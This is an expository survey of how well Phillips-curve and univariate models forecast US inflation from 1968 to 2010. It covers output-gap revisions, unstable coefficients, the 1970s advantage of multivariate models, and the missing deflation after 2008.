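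Estimates of the output gap can be badly wrong when forecasters need them. The Hodrick–Prescott filter, a common method, draws a smooth trend through output and treats the distance from that trend as the gap. Orphanides and van Norden found that, with the data available in early 1969, the filter put output below trend for the previous two years. With data up to 1999, it put output above trend in 1968. The opposite happened for early 1996, when the filter first put output above trend but put it below once later data were added.

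Adding a poorly measured output gap can make a forecast worse than leaving the gap out. Suppose a forecaster knows the true coefficient b but has only an early estimate of the gap. The error in that estimate adds b² times the average squared revision to the squared forecast error, while leaving the gap out adds b² times the variance of the true gap. Using the early estimate therefore makes the forecast worse if the typical revision is larger than the typical gap. In the 2004 version of their paper, Orphanides and van Norden report that the ratio of the typical revision to the typical gap for 1969–2003 ranged from 0.63 to 1.63 across twelve methods and exceeded 1 for half of them. This comparison slightly overstates the harm, because part of a revision can be a constant shift that the regression's own constant absorbs, and a cautious forecaster could use a coefficient smaller than b.

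The table shows four of the methods. The last two columns give the RMSEs of year-ahead CPI inflation forecasts for 1984–2002, relative to the AR model's.

| How the gap is estimated | Early and final estimates have opposite signs | Typical revision / typical gap | Relative RMSE, final gap | Relative RMSE, real-time gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a straight-line trend | 58% of quarters | 1.63 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
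| Hodrick–Prescott filter | 45% | 1.05 | 0.98 | 1.35 |
| Kuttner's model, which includes a Phillips curve | 61% | 1.54 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| Band-pass filter, which keeps swings of 1.5 to 8 years | 36% | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

With final gaps, all twelve models beat the AR model in these years, but with real-time gaps, all except the band-pass filter did worse than it. The gaps may not explain all of this difference, because the forecasts with final gaps also used lags chosen with hindsight. That choice made no difference to the AR model's error after 1984, but it may have helped the other models.

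Most of the revisions come from new estimates of the trend, not from corrections to GDP figures. In March 1988 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, complained that the economy's potential is hard to measure. He called capacity "a very dubious concept", as quoted by Meade and Thornton, because nobody knows whether the economy has reached it until firms fail to meet customers' orders.

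Measurement error cannot fully explain the worse forecasts, because a model that needs no estimate of potential output also lost its advantage over the AR model. Orphanides and van Norden replaced the output gap with output growth and, using real-time data, found an RMSE relative to the AR model of 0.83 in 1969–83 but 1.01 in 1984–2002. The growth model still beat most of the gap models in both periods. Many of the comparisons in which Phillips curves performed poorly used revised data, so errors in the first published GDP figures cannot explain those results.

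Orphanides and van Norden changed their emphasis between versions of their paper. In 2003 they compared real-time and final gaps in forecasts that reselected the lags every quarter, and real-time gaps did better for 8 of 14 models in both halves of the sample. They concluded that the main problem was an unstable relation between the gap and inflation. In 2004, with four more years of data and a different rule for choosing lags, real-time gaps made the forecasts worse for 8 of 12 models over the whole period. The measured effect of revisions on forecasts therefore depends partly on how the researcher sets up the test.

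### Coefficients that change

Suppose each point of unemployment above the NAIRU used to lower the following year's inflation by 0.4 points and now lowers it by only 0.1, a change economists call a flatter Phillips curve. A regression that mixes old and new data might estimate the effect at 0.3. If unemployment is 2 points above the NAIRU, the model lowers its forecast by 0.6 points when it should lower it by 0.2, an error of 0.4. A forecaster who ignores unemployment makes an error of only 0.2. In general, including a variable is worse than leaving it out when its estimated coefficient is more than twice the true one or has the wrong sign.

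Roberts and Gordon reached conflicting estimates of whether the US Phillips curve became flatter, but there is stronger evidence that forecasting relations changed in some way. When Orphanides and van Norden fitted equations with an output gap to the whole period, the gap improved the fit mainly before 1984. After that, neither final nor real-time gaps gave a statistically significant improvement over the AR model, even in-sample.

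Cecchetti and colleagues' results show how hard it was to choose the best covariate. They added each of 19 covariates separately to an AR model and forecast CPI inflation over 13 overlapping two-year periods, from 1985–86 to 1997–98. Adding unemployment improved the forecast in only two periods, even though the model used unemployment's actual future values. Eleven different covariates gave the best forecast in at least one period. M1, a narrow measure of the money supply, gave the worst forecast in six periods, including 1996–97, but the best in 1997–98, when its RMSE was 0.34 points, compared with 2.12 for the AR model.

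Unstable relations would also explain why good in-sample fit did not lead to good forecasts in Cecchetti's earlier study, *Inflation Indicators and Inflation Policy* (1995). He described the link between these covariates and inflation as "neither very strong nor very stable". If a coefficient shifts after the sample ends, the covariate that fitted best may do the most damage, because it has the largest weight in the regression. Chance could produce the same pattern, since the best of 18 or 19 covariates in any short period does well partly by luck.

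### Was there less left to predict?

Inflation became much steadier after the mid-1980s, so perhaps covariates had little left to explain. D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico (2009), in *(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability*, examined this with 131 monthly American series. They compared several methods with a naive forecast, a random walk that also allows for inflation's average drift over the previous ten years. One method was an AR model with added factors extracted from all the series.

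For CPI inflation a year ahead, the naive forecast's RMSE fell from 3.07 percentage points in 1971–84 to 1.25 in 1985–2002. The factor model's RMSE fell less, from about 2.0 to 1.4, so its RMSE relative to the naive forecast's rose from 0.66 to 1.15. In an earlier version of the paper, Giannone, D'Agostino and Surico link this loss of relative accuracy to a breakdown in the predictive power of economic activity, especially housing.

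A covariate with coefficient b can reduce the squared error by at most b² times its own variance. Unemployment can therefore improve the forecast less when it varies less, even if b stays the same. But if the variance of inflation falls in the same proportion, unemployment still explains the same share of it. The two did fall by similar proportions, with the squared error of the naive forecast down 83 percent for CPI inflation and 77 percent for unemployment. Lower volatility alone would therefore have left the relative RMSE about the same.

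D'Agostino and colleagues checked this with a simulation. They estimated a VAR for three factors and CPI inflation separately for each period, then combined one period's coefficients with the other's shocks. The table shows the VAR's RMSE in the simulated data relative to that of the naive forecast.

| | Shocks from 1971–84 | Shocks from 1985–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients from 1971–84 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
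| Coefficients from 1985–2002 | 0.95 | 1.01 |

For the CPI, the VAR lost its lead much more because the coefficients changed than because the shocks became smaller. It would have kept most of its lead in the calmer later period with the early coefficients, and lost most of it even in the turbulent 1970s with the later ones. For producer prices, the lead disappeared only when both the coefficients and the shocks changed. The results also held in simulated samples of 2,000 observations, where estimation error is tiny, so too little data cannot be the main reason for the decline.

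Outdated coefficients cannot be the whole explanation, because forecasters who could use judgement also lost their lead. For the GDP deflator four quarters ahead, relative RMSE rose between 1975–84 and 1985–99 from 0.48 to 1.09 for the Federal Reserve staff's Greenbook forecasts, and from 0.57 to 1.35 for professional forecasters surveyed at the time. The staff seem to have adapted to some extent, since Meade and Thornton found that the output gap contributed less and less to Greenbook inflation forecasts between 1982 and 2003. If slow adjustment had been the only problem, the staff should have recovered some of their advantage as they adapted. Much of what had been predictable about inflation before 1985 seems to have disappeared.

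### A flatter curve or better policy?

Researchers can measure how much estimation error worsens a forecast by lengthening a simulated sample, and how much data revisions worsen it by comparing early data with later data. It is much harder to tell a flatter Phillips curve from a central bank that offsets more of the shocks it foresees, because both lower the coefficient on the output gap.

To see this, add to the bank's policy a part of the gap, d, that it did not intend, such as a slump it failed to prevent:

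xₜ = −sₜ/κ + dₜ

Inflation is then π* + κdₜ + eₜ₊₁. If d is unrelated to the shocks, a regression of inflation on the output gap gives a coefficient of

κ × variance of d / (variance of d + variance of s/κ)

Suppose κ stays at 0.5 and the gaps that the bank creates on purpose have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the unintended gaps have a standard deviation of 2, the estimated coefficient is 0.5 × 4/5 = 0.4. If the bank gets better at preventing slumps and booms, and the standard deviation of the unintended gaps falls to 0.5, the estimate drops to 0.5 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.1. A researcher would conclude that the curve had become a quarter as steep, although κ had not changed. The simulation by D’Agostino and colleagues cannot distinguish a flatter curve from a change in policy, because a change in policy also changes a VAR's coefficients.

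To separate the effect of the output gap from that of the shocks, a researcher needs movements in the gap that the central bank did not create to offset a shock. One approach is to include the shocks in the equation, as the triangle model does. This may be one reason why Gordon finds a larger and steadier effect of unemployment than Roberts. The approach works only as well as the researcher can measure the shocks. If the bank offset them perfectly, the gap and the shocks would move together so closely that no regression could separate their effects. McLeay and Tenreyro also use data on American metropolitan areas. The Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it cannot offset both a boom in one city and a slump in another at once.

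The distinction matters most to forecasters when policy changes. If the Phillips curve is flat, the output gap will remain a poor predictor of inflation. But if the curve is steep and good policy has masked the relationship, the gap will become informative again as soon as the central bank stops offsetting the shocks. A model estimated while the bank was offsetting them will then give the gap far too little weight.

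## What gave multivariate models the edge between 1968 and 1984?

At the end of 1968, US unemployment was 3.4 percent and consumer prices were rising by almost 5 percent a year. A recession in 1970 raised unemployment to about 6 percent but barely slowed inflation, and in August 1971 President Nixon imposed wage and price controls. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, shortly before the controls ended. Inflation passed 12 percent in 1974, and unemployment reached 9 percent the following spring. Economists call this combination of high inflation and a weak economy stagflation.

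Inflation fell to about 5 percent in 1976, then climbed again, and oil prices more than doubled after the Iranian revolution of 1979. That October the Federal Reserve, under Paul Volcker, began to tighten monetary policy severely. By the end of 1982, unemployment had reached 10.8 percent and inflation had fallen from more than 14 percent in early 1980 to below 4 percent.

Between 1968 and 1984, Phillips curve models that let past inflation pass fully into current inflation usually beat univariate models at forecasting the CPI. The 1960s version of the curve failed in these years, when inflation and unemployment often rose together. In *The Phillips Curve is Alive and Well*, Gordon calls the mid-1970s the greatest failure in the curve's history.

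### Where extrapolation went wrong

The table applies two simple forecasts to December-to-December CPI inflation. The first is the Atkeson–Ohanian forecast. The second subtracts 0.4 points from the first for each point by which unemployment exceeded 6 percent the previous December, and adds 0.4 for each point below. Nobody published these forecasts, and the 0.4 and the 6 percent are illustrative.

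| Year | Unemployment, previous December | Atkeson–Ohanian forecast | Forecast with unemployment | Actual inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 4.9 | 8.7 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| 1975 | 7.2 | 12.3 | 11.8 | 6.9 |
| 1976 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 1977 | 7.8 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| 1978 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| 1979 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 13.3 |
| 1980 | 6.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 12.5 |
| 1981 | 7.2 | 12.5 | 12.0 | 8.9 |
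| 1982 | 8.5 | 8.9 | 7.9 | 3.8 |
| 1983 | 10.8 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 1984 | 8.3 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.9 |

The Atkeson–Ohanian forecast's errors were largest in 1975 and 1982, when it extrapolated high inflation just as inflation was falling sharply. Unemployment was already high before both years, so including it lowered the forecast, though by much too little. Adding unemployment made the forecast worse in 1977, 1978, 1983 and 1984. The forecast with unemployment still has the lower RMSE, at 3.0 points against 3.2, because it reduced the two largest errors.

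Estimated models behaved similarly. Stock and Watson found that the triangle model and their unemployment model both had their greatest success in forecasting the fall in inflation in the early 1980s, after unemployment jumped in 1980. Once inflation was falling, the AR model over-extrapolated the decline. So did the unemployment model, as in the 1983 row above, but the triangle model did not.

One likely reason is that the models weight recent inflation differently. An AR model estimated on data from the 1970s relies heavily on the latest quarter or two, and consumer prices hardly rose in the winter of 1982–83. The triangle model spreads its weight over six years of past inflation, so a few very low quarters change its forecast less.

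### The size of the advantage

In their 2008 comparison, Stock and Watson report these RMSEs relative to the UC-SV model for year-ahead forecasts of headline CPI inflation. The UC-SV model's own RMSE was 1.99 points in the first period and 2.35 in the second.

| Model | 1968–1976 | 1977–1984 |
|---|---|---|
| AR | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| Atkeson–Ohanian | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| Output growth, all past data | 0.88 | 0.93 |
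| Unemployment, all past data | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Unemployment, latest ten years | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Average of activity forecasts | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Average of forecasts with other covariates | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| Triangle model | no result | 0.94 |
| Triangle model without supply shocks | no result | 1.02 |

In 1977–1984, the averaged activity forecast had an RMSE of about 2.0 points, roughly a third of a point less than the UC-SV model's, which gives a relative RMSE of 0.86. (Stock and Watson date this ratio to 1977–1982 in their text, but the column in their table runs to 1984.) The gain did not depend on picking the right measure of activity. All 15 Phillips curves that they estimated on all past data, with lags chosen by the AIC, beat the UC-SV model in that period, with relative RMSEs from 0.79, for the level of housing permits, to 0.95.

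Forecasts with other covariates, such as wages and interest rates, were on average no better than those from the UC-SV model in either period. For example, a model with the gap between one-year and three-month interest rates had relative RMSEs of 1.10 and 1.05 in the two periods.

The advantage looks larger against an AR model. Dividing the unemployment model's figures by the AR model's gives 0.88 in both periods, close to the 0.89 that Stock and Watson found for 1970–1983 in their 1999 study. In *An Evaluation of the Forecast Performance of Alternative Models of Inflation*, Stockton and Glassman (1987) tested a version of the triangle model over 1977–1984, using an output gap and 16 quarters of past inflation. Stock and Watson calculated from those results that the model's RMSE two years ahead was 0.80 times that of a four-lag AR model.

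That figure probably overstates the triangle model's accuracy. Stock and Watson describe it as a pseudo out-of-sample result, but Stockton and Glassman's simulations seem to have used the actual later values of the covariates, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Stockton and Glassman called the results "somewhat discouraging" for all the theories they tested, and accuracy often varied more among models of the same type than between types. But they did find that the Phillips curve was substantially better than its rivals during the disinflation of 1981–1984.

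### Weaker results before 1977

The evidence for 1968–1976 is much less solid. Stock and Watson estimated 12 Phillips curves on all past data, again choosing lags by the AIC, and ten of them beat the UC-SV model at forecasting the CPI. When they used only the latest ten years of data, just one did. A forecaster in 1970 who followed the usual advice to drop old data would have estimated the effect of unemployment almost entirely from the 1960s, a decade with one short recession near its start. The full sample also included the recessions of 1953–54 and 1957–58.

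The results also depend on the price index. In 1968–1976, the averaged activity forecast beat the UC-SV model only for the headline CPI, where its RMSE was 3 percent lower. Its RMSE relative to UC-SV was 1.00 for the GDP deflator and 1.07 for the PCE deflator. In 1977–1984, it was more accurate than UC-SV for all five measures of inflation, with relative RMSEs between 0.86 and 0.97.

The missing triangle result leaves a gap in the evidence on the first oil shock. Stock and Watson required at least 40 quarters of data for every forecast in a period, and the triangle model's 24 lags use up the first six years of a sample that starts in 1953. They write that the triangle and unemployment models beat the AR model almost continuously from 1965 to 1990. But the AR model was the weaker benchmark, so this does not show how the triangle model would have done against the UC-SV model.

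### Why unemployment helped

At the end of 1981, inflation over the past year was 8.9 percent and unemployment was 8.5 percent and rising. A univariate forecaster could use only the inflation figure. The unemployment figure also contained information about inflation in 1982, because weak demand takes time to slow wages and prices.

Unemployment improved forecasts more at longer horizons, as we would expect if its effect on inflation takes time. The errors that Stock and Watson (2007) report for the GDP deflator over 1970–1983 imply that the unemployment model's RMSE was 0.94 times the AR model's one year ahead and 0.78 times two years ahead. The two-year figure is less certain because 14 years contain only seven separate two-year spans.

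The size of the unemployment gap also mattered. With a coefficient of −0.4, a gap of half a point changes the forecast by only 0.2 points, and errors in estimating the NAIRU can easily outweigh that effect. The gap of almost 5 points at the end of 1982 changes the forecast by 1.9 points.

The trend of inflation also moved more in this period, so univariate models could miss larger changes. Stock and Watson estimate that the trend's quarterly steps had a standard deviation of nearly 1.5 points from the 1970s to 1983, compared with about 0.5 before. Four independent steps of 1.5 points produce a typical movement of 3 points over a year (√4 × 1.5), so even a weak early warning from the wider economy was valuable.

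### Did supply shocks help as well?

Gordon explains in *Friedman and Phelps on the Phillips Curve* how an oil shock can raise inflation and unemployment together. Suppose total spending, measured in current dollars, grows by 10 percent a year. If inflation is 6 percent, output can grow by about 4 percent. If an oil shock raises inflation to 11 percent and spending still grows by 10 percent, output has to shrink by about 1 percent, and unemployment rises.

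Knowing about the shock helps a forecaster interpret high inflation. Suppose inflation has risen from 6 to 10 percent entirely because of energy prices, which have now stopped rising faster than other prices. The Atkeson–Ohanian forecast is 10 percent. The triangle model can forecast a lower rate, depending on how much of the increase has spread to other prices, although it still cannot predict the next shock.

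They also ran a univariate model with the same 24 lags of inflation and a triangle model without the supply shock terms, so their results allow a rough test of what each part of the triangle model contributed. The table gives RMSEs for 1977–1984 relative to the UC-SV model.

| Inflation measure | Past inflation only | With unemployment | With unemployment and supply shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline CPI | 1.18 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
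| Core CPI | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| Headline PCE deflator | 1.10 | 0.98 | 1.14 |
| Core PCE deflator | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.69 |
| GDP deflator | 1.34 | 1.22 | 1.08 |

Adding unemployment reduced the forecast errors for four of the five inflation measures, though a little of the difference may arise because the model that uses only past inflation has no constant. Adding the supply shocks improved the forecasts of the headline CPI and the GDP deflator but worsened the other three, especially core PCE inflation, where the forecasts became much worse. With the supply shocks included, the triangle model beat the UC-SV model only for the headline CPI.

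Some of this is unsurprising, since core inflation leaves out the food and energy prices that the shocks affect most directly. But the headline PCE deflator includes them, and its forecasts got worse too. Estimation error is a plausible cause, because the supply shock terms add 11 coefficients, which a forecaster in 1977 had to estimate from fewer than 20 years of data with only one large oil shock.

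Stock and Watson nevertheless write that the triangle model did particularly well for all five inflation measures during the disinflation of the early 1980s, so its losses over 1977–1984 as a whole must come from other years. The case for unemployment and other activity measures is much broader than the case for supply shocks, which rests on the headline CPI, the GDP deflator and a few years of falling inflation.

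Economists' explanations of stagflation have also changed. Goutsmedt found that in the late 1970s and early 1980s they centred on supply shocks and inertia. In the 1990s, economists writing in a new literature blamed monetary policy instead and hardly referred to the earlier work. If policy was the main cause, the triangle model's supply shock terms may partly measure how the Federal Reserve responded to oil prices, and their coefficients would change when its response did.

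### The models that failed

In Phillips curves from the 1960s, the coefficients on past inflation summed to well below one. Such an equation keeps predicting a return to the low inflation of earlier years. Suppose the sum is 0.5 and inflation normally settles at 2.5 percent. With unemployment at the NAIRU and inflation at 9 percent, as in 1978, the forecast for 1979 is 5.75 percent, compared with actual inflation of 13.3 percent.

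Stock and Watson require the coefficients on past inflation to sum to one in all their Phillips curves, even for forecasts dated 1968, when Friedman and Phelps had only just made the theoretical case for this restriction. Most economists at the time would have used an equation without it, and that equation later failed. This further weakens the 1968–1976 results.

Monetarist models, which forecast inflation from growth in the money supply, also used information beyond past inflation. All those that Stockton and Glassman tested did worse than the four-lag AR model, some much worse. By contrast, *The Forecast Performance of Alternative Models of Inflation*, a 1988 article in the Richmond Fed's *Economic Review*, reports that a model based on the demand for M2, a broad measure of money that includes savings deposits, described inflation in 1977–1987 more accurately than a Phillips curve. Three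 of those years came after the disinflation, so the two findings cover slightly different periods.

### Was the triangle model built to fit the 1970s?

A pseudo out-of-sample test cannot remove hindsight from the choice of model. Gordon developed the triangle model because older Phillips curves had failed in the mid-1970s. He knew by then that food, energy and import prices mattered, and that price controls had distorted the data.

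The price control terms reflect detailed hindsight. Stock and Watson take them from a paper Gordon published in 1982. The term for the end of the controls gives the second half of 1974 four times as much weight as the quarters just before and after it. The 1982 version of the model also allowed the equation's constant to shift in 1970–1975 and again in 1976–1980. Gordon had dropped those shifts by 1990, and Stock and Watson use the 1990 version, so nobody could have used exactly this model in 1977, when their test begins.

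Gordon replies in *The Phillips Curve Now and Then* that he developed the model in the mid-1970s, and that later experience twice validated the version he had estimated a decade earlier. One of the two tests was how much output the country would lose in bringing inflation down. This is a fair defence for the disinflation, which came after he had built the main parts of the model, but not for the first oil shock, which inspired the model and so cannot also be used to test it.

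The UC-SV model benefits from hindsight too. The objection applies less to simpler Phillips curves, because they need no special terms for oil or price controls. The average of their forecasts beat the triangle model in 1977–1984 for every measure of inflation.

Orphanides and van Norden's real-time forecasts were also more accurate than an AR model's before 1983, so the advantage did not depend on revised data.

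Forecasts recorded at the time are the best protection against hindsight. For the GDP deflator in 1975–1984, both the Federal Reserve staff and professional forecasters made errors roughly half the size of a naive forecast's. Christopher Sims likewise found in 2002 that the staff beat the Atkeson–Ohanian forecast over 1979–1995 but not over 1984–1995, so their advantage came from the first five years. The forecasters' success shows that people could use information beyond past inflation to make better forecasts in real time in those years. It does not show that any particular equation worked, because they used judgement as well as models.

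## Why did multivariate models win around the 1990 recession and lose their edge afterwards?

Oil prices collapsed in early 1986, and CPI inflation dropped to about 1 percent that year. Stock and Watson (2008) found that the triangle model missed the drop and then predicted that it would last longer than it did. Phillips curve forecasts did better after the recession of July 1990 to March 1991. Unemployment rose from 5.2 percent in June 1990 to 7.8 percent two years later, and core CPI inflation fell from 5.2 percent in 1990 to 3.3 percent in 1992. But core inflation was not high in 2000, even though unemployment was about 4 percent. When unemployment reached 10 percent in 2009, standard Phillips curves predicted deflation that did not occur.

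### Core inflation after the 1990 recession

For core CPI inflation in 1985–1992, the unemployment model's RMSE was 0.83 times the UC-SV model's, or about 0.48 points against 0.58. The gains for headline inflation were much smaller, with relative RMSEs of 0.98 for the unemployment model and 0.96 for the averaged activity forecast.

Oil explains most of this contrast. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 raised oil prices sharply for a few months, and headline CPI inflation went from 6.1 percent in 1990 to 3.1 percent in 1991. No domestic activity measure could have predicted that. The UC-SV model's RMSE for headline inflation was 1.39 points, a mean squared error of 1.93, compared with 0.34 for core inflation. Adding unemployment reduced the mean squared error for core inflation by about 0.10. The same reduction for headline inflation would give a relative RMSE of 0.97, almost exactly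 what the unemployment model achieved. Unemployment was therefore about as informative for headline inflation as for core inflation, but the large errors caused by oil made the improvement look small.

The win also depended on the activity measure, the price index and the estimation sample. Stock and Watson estimated 20 Phillips curves on all past data with lags chosen by the AIC, and only six beat the UC-SV model for core CPI. The unemployment model's RMSE relative to the UC-SV model was 0.91 for the GDP deflator but 1.01 for core PCE inflation. When they used only the latest ten years of data, the unemployment model's relative RMSE for core CPI rose from 0.83 to 1.52, and all 20 Phillips curves had RMSEs at least 26 percent higher than the UC-SV model's.

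A likely reason is that the Phillips curve had been unusually steep in the years that filled the ten-year samples. Ball and Mazumder (2011), in *Inflation Dynamics and the Great Recession*, estimate the equation

πₜ = average inflation over the previous four quarters + α(uₜ − u*) + error

For core CPI inflation, their estimate of α is −0.23 for 1960–1972, −0.69 for 1973–1984 and −0.25 for 1985–2007. A forecaster in 1986 who used only the latest ten years of data would have relied almost entirely on 1973–1984 and exaggerated the effect of unemployment. The longer sample gave those years less weight because it also included the 1950s and 1960s.

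### The boom of the later 1990s

Unemployment fell from 7.4 percent at the end of 1992 to 3.9 percent at the end of 2000. Core CPI inflation drifted down from 3.3 percent in 1992 to 1.9 percent in 1999, then rose only to 2.6 percent in 2000. The unemployment model whose relative RMSE had been 0.83 now had one of 1.92. The model estimated on the ten-year sample did better this time, at 1.34, probably because its sample no longer included the years when the Phillips curve was steep and its estimates adjusted sooner to a lower NAIRU.

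Using the level of unemployment as a predictor caused much of the trouble. A Phillips curve with the change in unemployment had a relative RMSE of 1.43, and one with GDP growth had 1.02. Neither version needs an estimate of the NAIRU, which seems to have fallen in these years.

Stock and Watson say that strong productivity growth, which nobody had yet measured properly, held inflation down in the second half of the 1990s. If wages rise by 4 percent a year and output per hour by 1.5 percent, labour costs per unit of output rise by 2.5 percent. If productivity growth then increases to 2.5 percent and wage growth stays the same, unit labour costs rise by only 1.5 percent, and firms can raise prices more slowly even though workers are scarce. The effect fades once wages catch up. Until then, a Phillips curve with no productivity term will make it look as if the NAIRU has fallen.

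Stock and Watson give no estimate of the productivity effect, but their results allow an indirect check. They ran the triangle model with a fixed NAIRU and with a drifting one, each with and without the supply shock terms. The table gives RMSEs for 1993–2000 relative to that of the UC-SV model.

| Inflation measure | Fixed NAIRU, no supply shocks | Drifting NAIRU, no supply shocks | Fixed NAIRU, supply shocks | Drifting NAIRU, supply shocks |
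|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline CPI | 1.34 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| Core CPI | 2.34 | 1.63 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| Headline PCE deflator | 1.38 | 1.16 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Core PCE deflator | 2.20 | 1.48 | 1.80 | 1.37 |
| GDP deflator | 1.64 | 1.33 | 1.22 | 1.07 |

Letting the NAIRU drift made the forecasts more accurate for all five measures, as we would expect if the productivity explanation were right. This doesn't prove the explanation, because an ageing workforce or better ways of finding jobs could also have lowered the NAIRU. Adding the supply shock terms also improved the forecasts for all five measures. A rising dollar made imports cheaper in these years, which held down the prices of many goods besides food and energy. Even with both changes, the triangle model was less accurate than the UC-SV model in every comparison.

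### Why did the same models do well around 1999?

Stock and Watson seem to contradict themselves about the late 1990s. They write that Phillips curves forecast poorly in the second half of the decade, but also that the triangle model did well in the late 1990s for headline CPI inflation, headline PCE inflation and the GDP deflator.

The two statements cover different periods. The good result comes from the 15-quarter rolling RMSE centred on early 1999, which covers the spring of 1997 to the end of 2000. Phillips curves did badly in the windows centred on the mid-1990s, and those years pull the average for the whole of 1993–2000 above 1.

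Energy prices help explain what was special about 1999. Oil fell to about 11 dollars a barrel in December 1998 and had more than doubled a year later. Headline CPI inflation was 1.6 percent in 1998, 2.7 percent in 1999 and 3.4 percent in 2000. A forecaster who extrapolated the 1998 rate would have been 1.1 points too low for 1999. The triangle model includes supply shock terms, so it could account for the cheap oil and strong dollar of 1998 and forecast a higher rate.

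However, the unemployment model also did relatively well around 1999, even though it does not include energy or import prices. Very low unemployment had been pushing its forecasts up for years. In 1999 headline inflation rose, largely because of oil, so forecasts that had been too high became more accurate. Part of the model's success was therefore probably luck. Core CPI inflation fell to 1.9 percent that year, which is not what one would expect if low unemployment were raising inflation.

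### The deflation that did not come

Unemployment rose from about 5 percent at the end of 2007 to 10 percent in October 2009. In September 2010 John Williams, who soon became president of the San Francisco Fed, said that based on past severe recessions, he would have expected inflation to fall twice as much as it had.

Ball and Mazumder show that a standard Phillips curve predicted a much larger fall in inflation over 2008–2010 than occurred. They estimated their equation on 1960–2007, which gave an α of −0.47 for core CPI inflation, and then simulated 2008–2010. By the last quarter of 2010, the simulated four-quarter inflation rate was −4.3 percent, or −3.3 percent using the output gap instead of unemployment. Actual core inflation was 0.6 percent, down from 2.3 percent three years before.

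The simulated fall is so large because each quarter's low inflation lowers the starting point for the next. In this equation, one extra point of unemployment for a year eventually lowers inflation by 1.6 times α, or about 0.76 points, and inflation stays lower. Unemployment was roughly 4 points above the NAIRU in both 2009 and 2010, so each of those years eventually lowers inflation by about 3 points.

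Ball and Mazumder used the actual path of unemployment and the CBO's 2011 estimates of the NAIRU, so this was not a pseudo out-of-sample test. A forecaster in 2007 would have predicted much less deflation, but only because they would not have foreseen the recession's jump in unemployment.

### A flatter curve and a different core

Ball and Mazumder proposed two changes. The first was to estimate α on 1985–2007 only, which more than halved it. They argued that changing prices costs firms money, so firms do it less often when inflation is low and steady, and prices then respond less to weak demand. The estimates support this, because the curve was flat in the 1960s and after 1984, and steep in between.

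They also replaced core CPI inflation with the weighted median, which ranks about 40 components of the CPI by their price changes and takes the middle one, weighting each by how much people spend on it. Very large price changes therefore have little influence. In March 2007, for example, jewellery prices fell at an annual rate of 30 percent and car rental prices at 22 percent, which lowered core inflation but not the median. The median fell from 3.1 percent in late 2007 to 0.5 percent by late 2010, a larger drop than in core inflation. With the flatter curve alone, simulated core inflation was still about −1 percent. Using the median as well gave a simulated rate of 0.3 percent.

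A forecaster in 2007 could have chosen the 1985–2007 sample, but Ball and Mazumder chose the median after seeing what had happened. In a comment on their paper, Stock (2011) pointed out that the median was not needed. The same flatter curve predicted core PCE inflation of 0.67 percent for late 2010, and the actual figure was 0.80 percent. He could not explain why core CPI inflation fitted so much worse.

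Stock also questioned whether the Phillips curve had flattened. When he measured expected inflation by average inflation over the past year, as Ball and Mazumder do, the unemployment coefficient for core CPI went from −0.67 in 1973–1984 to −0.13 in 1985–2010. When he used the UC-SV trend instead, it went from −0.37 to −0.12, and he could no longer statistically reject a constant coefficient over 1960–2010. The apparent weakening of unemployment's effect may partly be a change in how people form expectations.

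### Expectations that held up

If people trust the central bank to keep inflation near a target, a slump may lower inflation without lowering expected inflation much. Economists call such expectations anchored. Ball and Mazumder take the anchor for core CPI inflation to be 2.5 percent. They estimate that about 100 percent of a change in core inflation passed into expectations in 1985, but only 40 to 70 percent in 2010.

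Suppose inflation has been 0.6 percent, unemployment is 4.3 points above the NAIRU and α is −0.2. Without an anchor, the forecast is 0.6 − 0.86, or about −0.3 percent. If expected inflation is instead halfway between past inflation and an anchor of 2.5 percent, it is 1.55 percent and the forecast is about 0.7 percent.

The evidence from the recession itself does not favour anchoring. Stock noted that most of the support for it came from a rise in inflation in 2004, and that Phillips curves without an anchor fitted 2008–2010 better. But the years after 2010 were a cleaner test, because the forecasts were made before the outcomes were known. Ball and Mazumder's equation without an anchor, which had explained 2008–2010 well, predicted deflation in 2011–2013. Their version with an anchor predicted positive inflation, although they said they were not confident in it. Actual core CPI inflation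 was 2.2 percent in 2011, 1.9 percent in 2012 and 1.7 percent in 2013.

In 2015 Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko gave almost the opposite account of expectations. They argued that firms expect roughly the same inflation as households, and that household expectations rose between 2009 and 2011 because oil prices did. By their account, this rise led firms to keep raising prices despite weak demand, and inflation might have fallen further if oil had been cheaper. Ball and Mazumder had found that expectations stopped responding to supply shocks in the 1980s, but they used a survey of professional forecasters, who react much less to petrol prices than households do.

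Other explanations are possible. In 2012, Stock and Watson called anchored expectations the "easy answer" and wanted researchers to rule out coincidences such as the rise in energy prices in 2010–11. They also mentioned that workers may resist wage cuts, which would matter more in a slump that starts with low inflation.

### The recession gap

Stock and Watson (2010), in *Modeling Inflation After the Crisis*, changed the measure of slack instead. Their recession gap is the difference between unemployment now and its lowest level in the current and previous 11 quarters:

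recession gapₜ = uₜ − min(uₜ, uₜ₋₁, …, uₜ₋₁₁)

In the last quarter of 2009, unemployment was 9.9 percent. Its lowest quarterly rate since the start of 2007 was 4.5 percent, so the recession gap was 5.4 points. The forecast for core PCE inflation over the next four quarters is

UC-SV trend − 0.18 × recession gap

A gap of 5.4 points lowers the forecast by about 1 point. With the coefficient estimated for 1984–2009 (−0.11), the reduction is only 0.6 points.

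A recession moves the UC-SV trend less when θ is high, so the trend then acts as a kind of anchor. In the one-quarter version of the model, each point of the gap lowers the next quarter's inflation by 0.10 points. A 4-point gap that lasts a year then lowers the trend by 4 × 4 × 0.10 × (1 − θ), which is 1.2 points if θ is 0.25 and 0.24 points if θ is 0.85.

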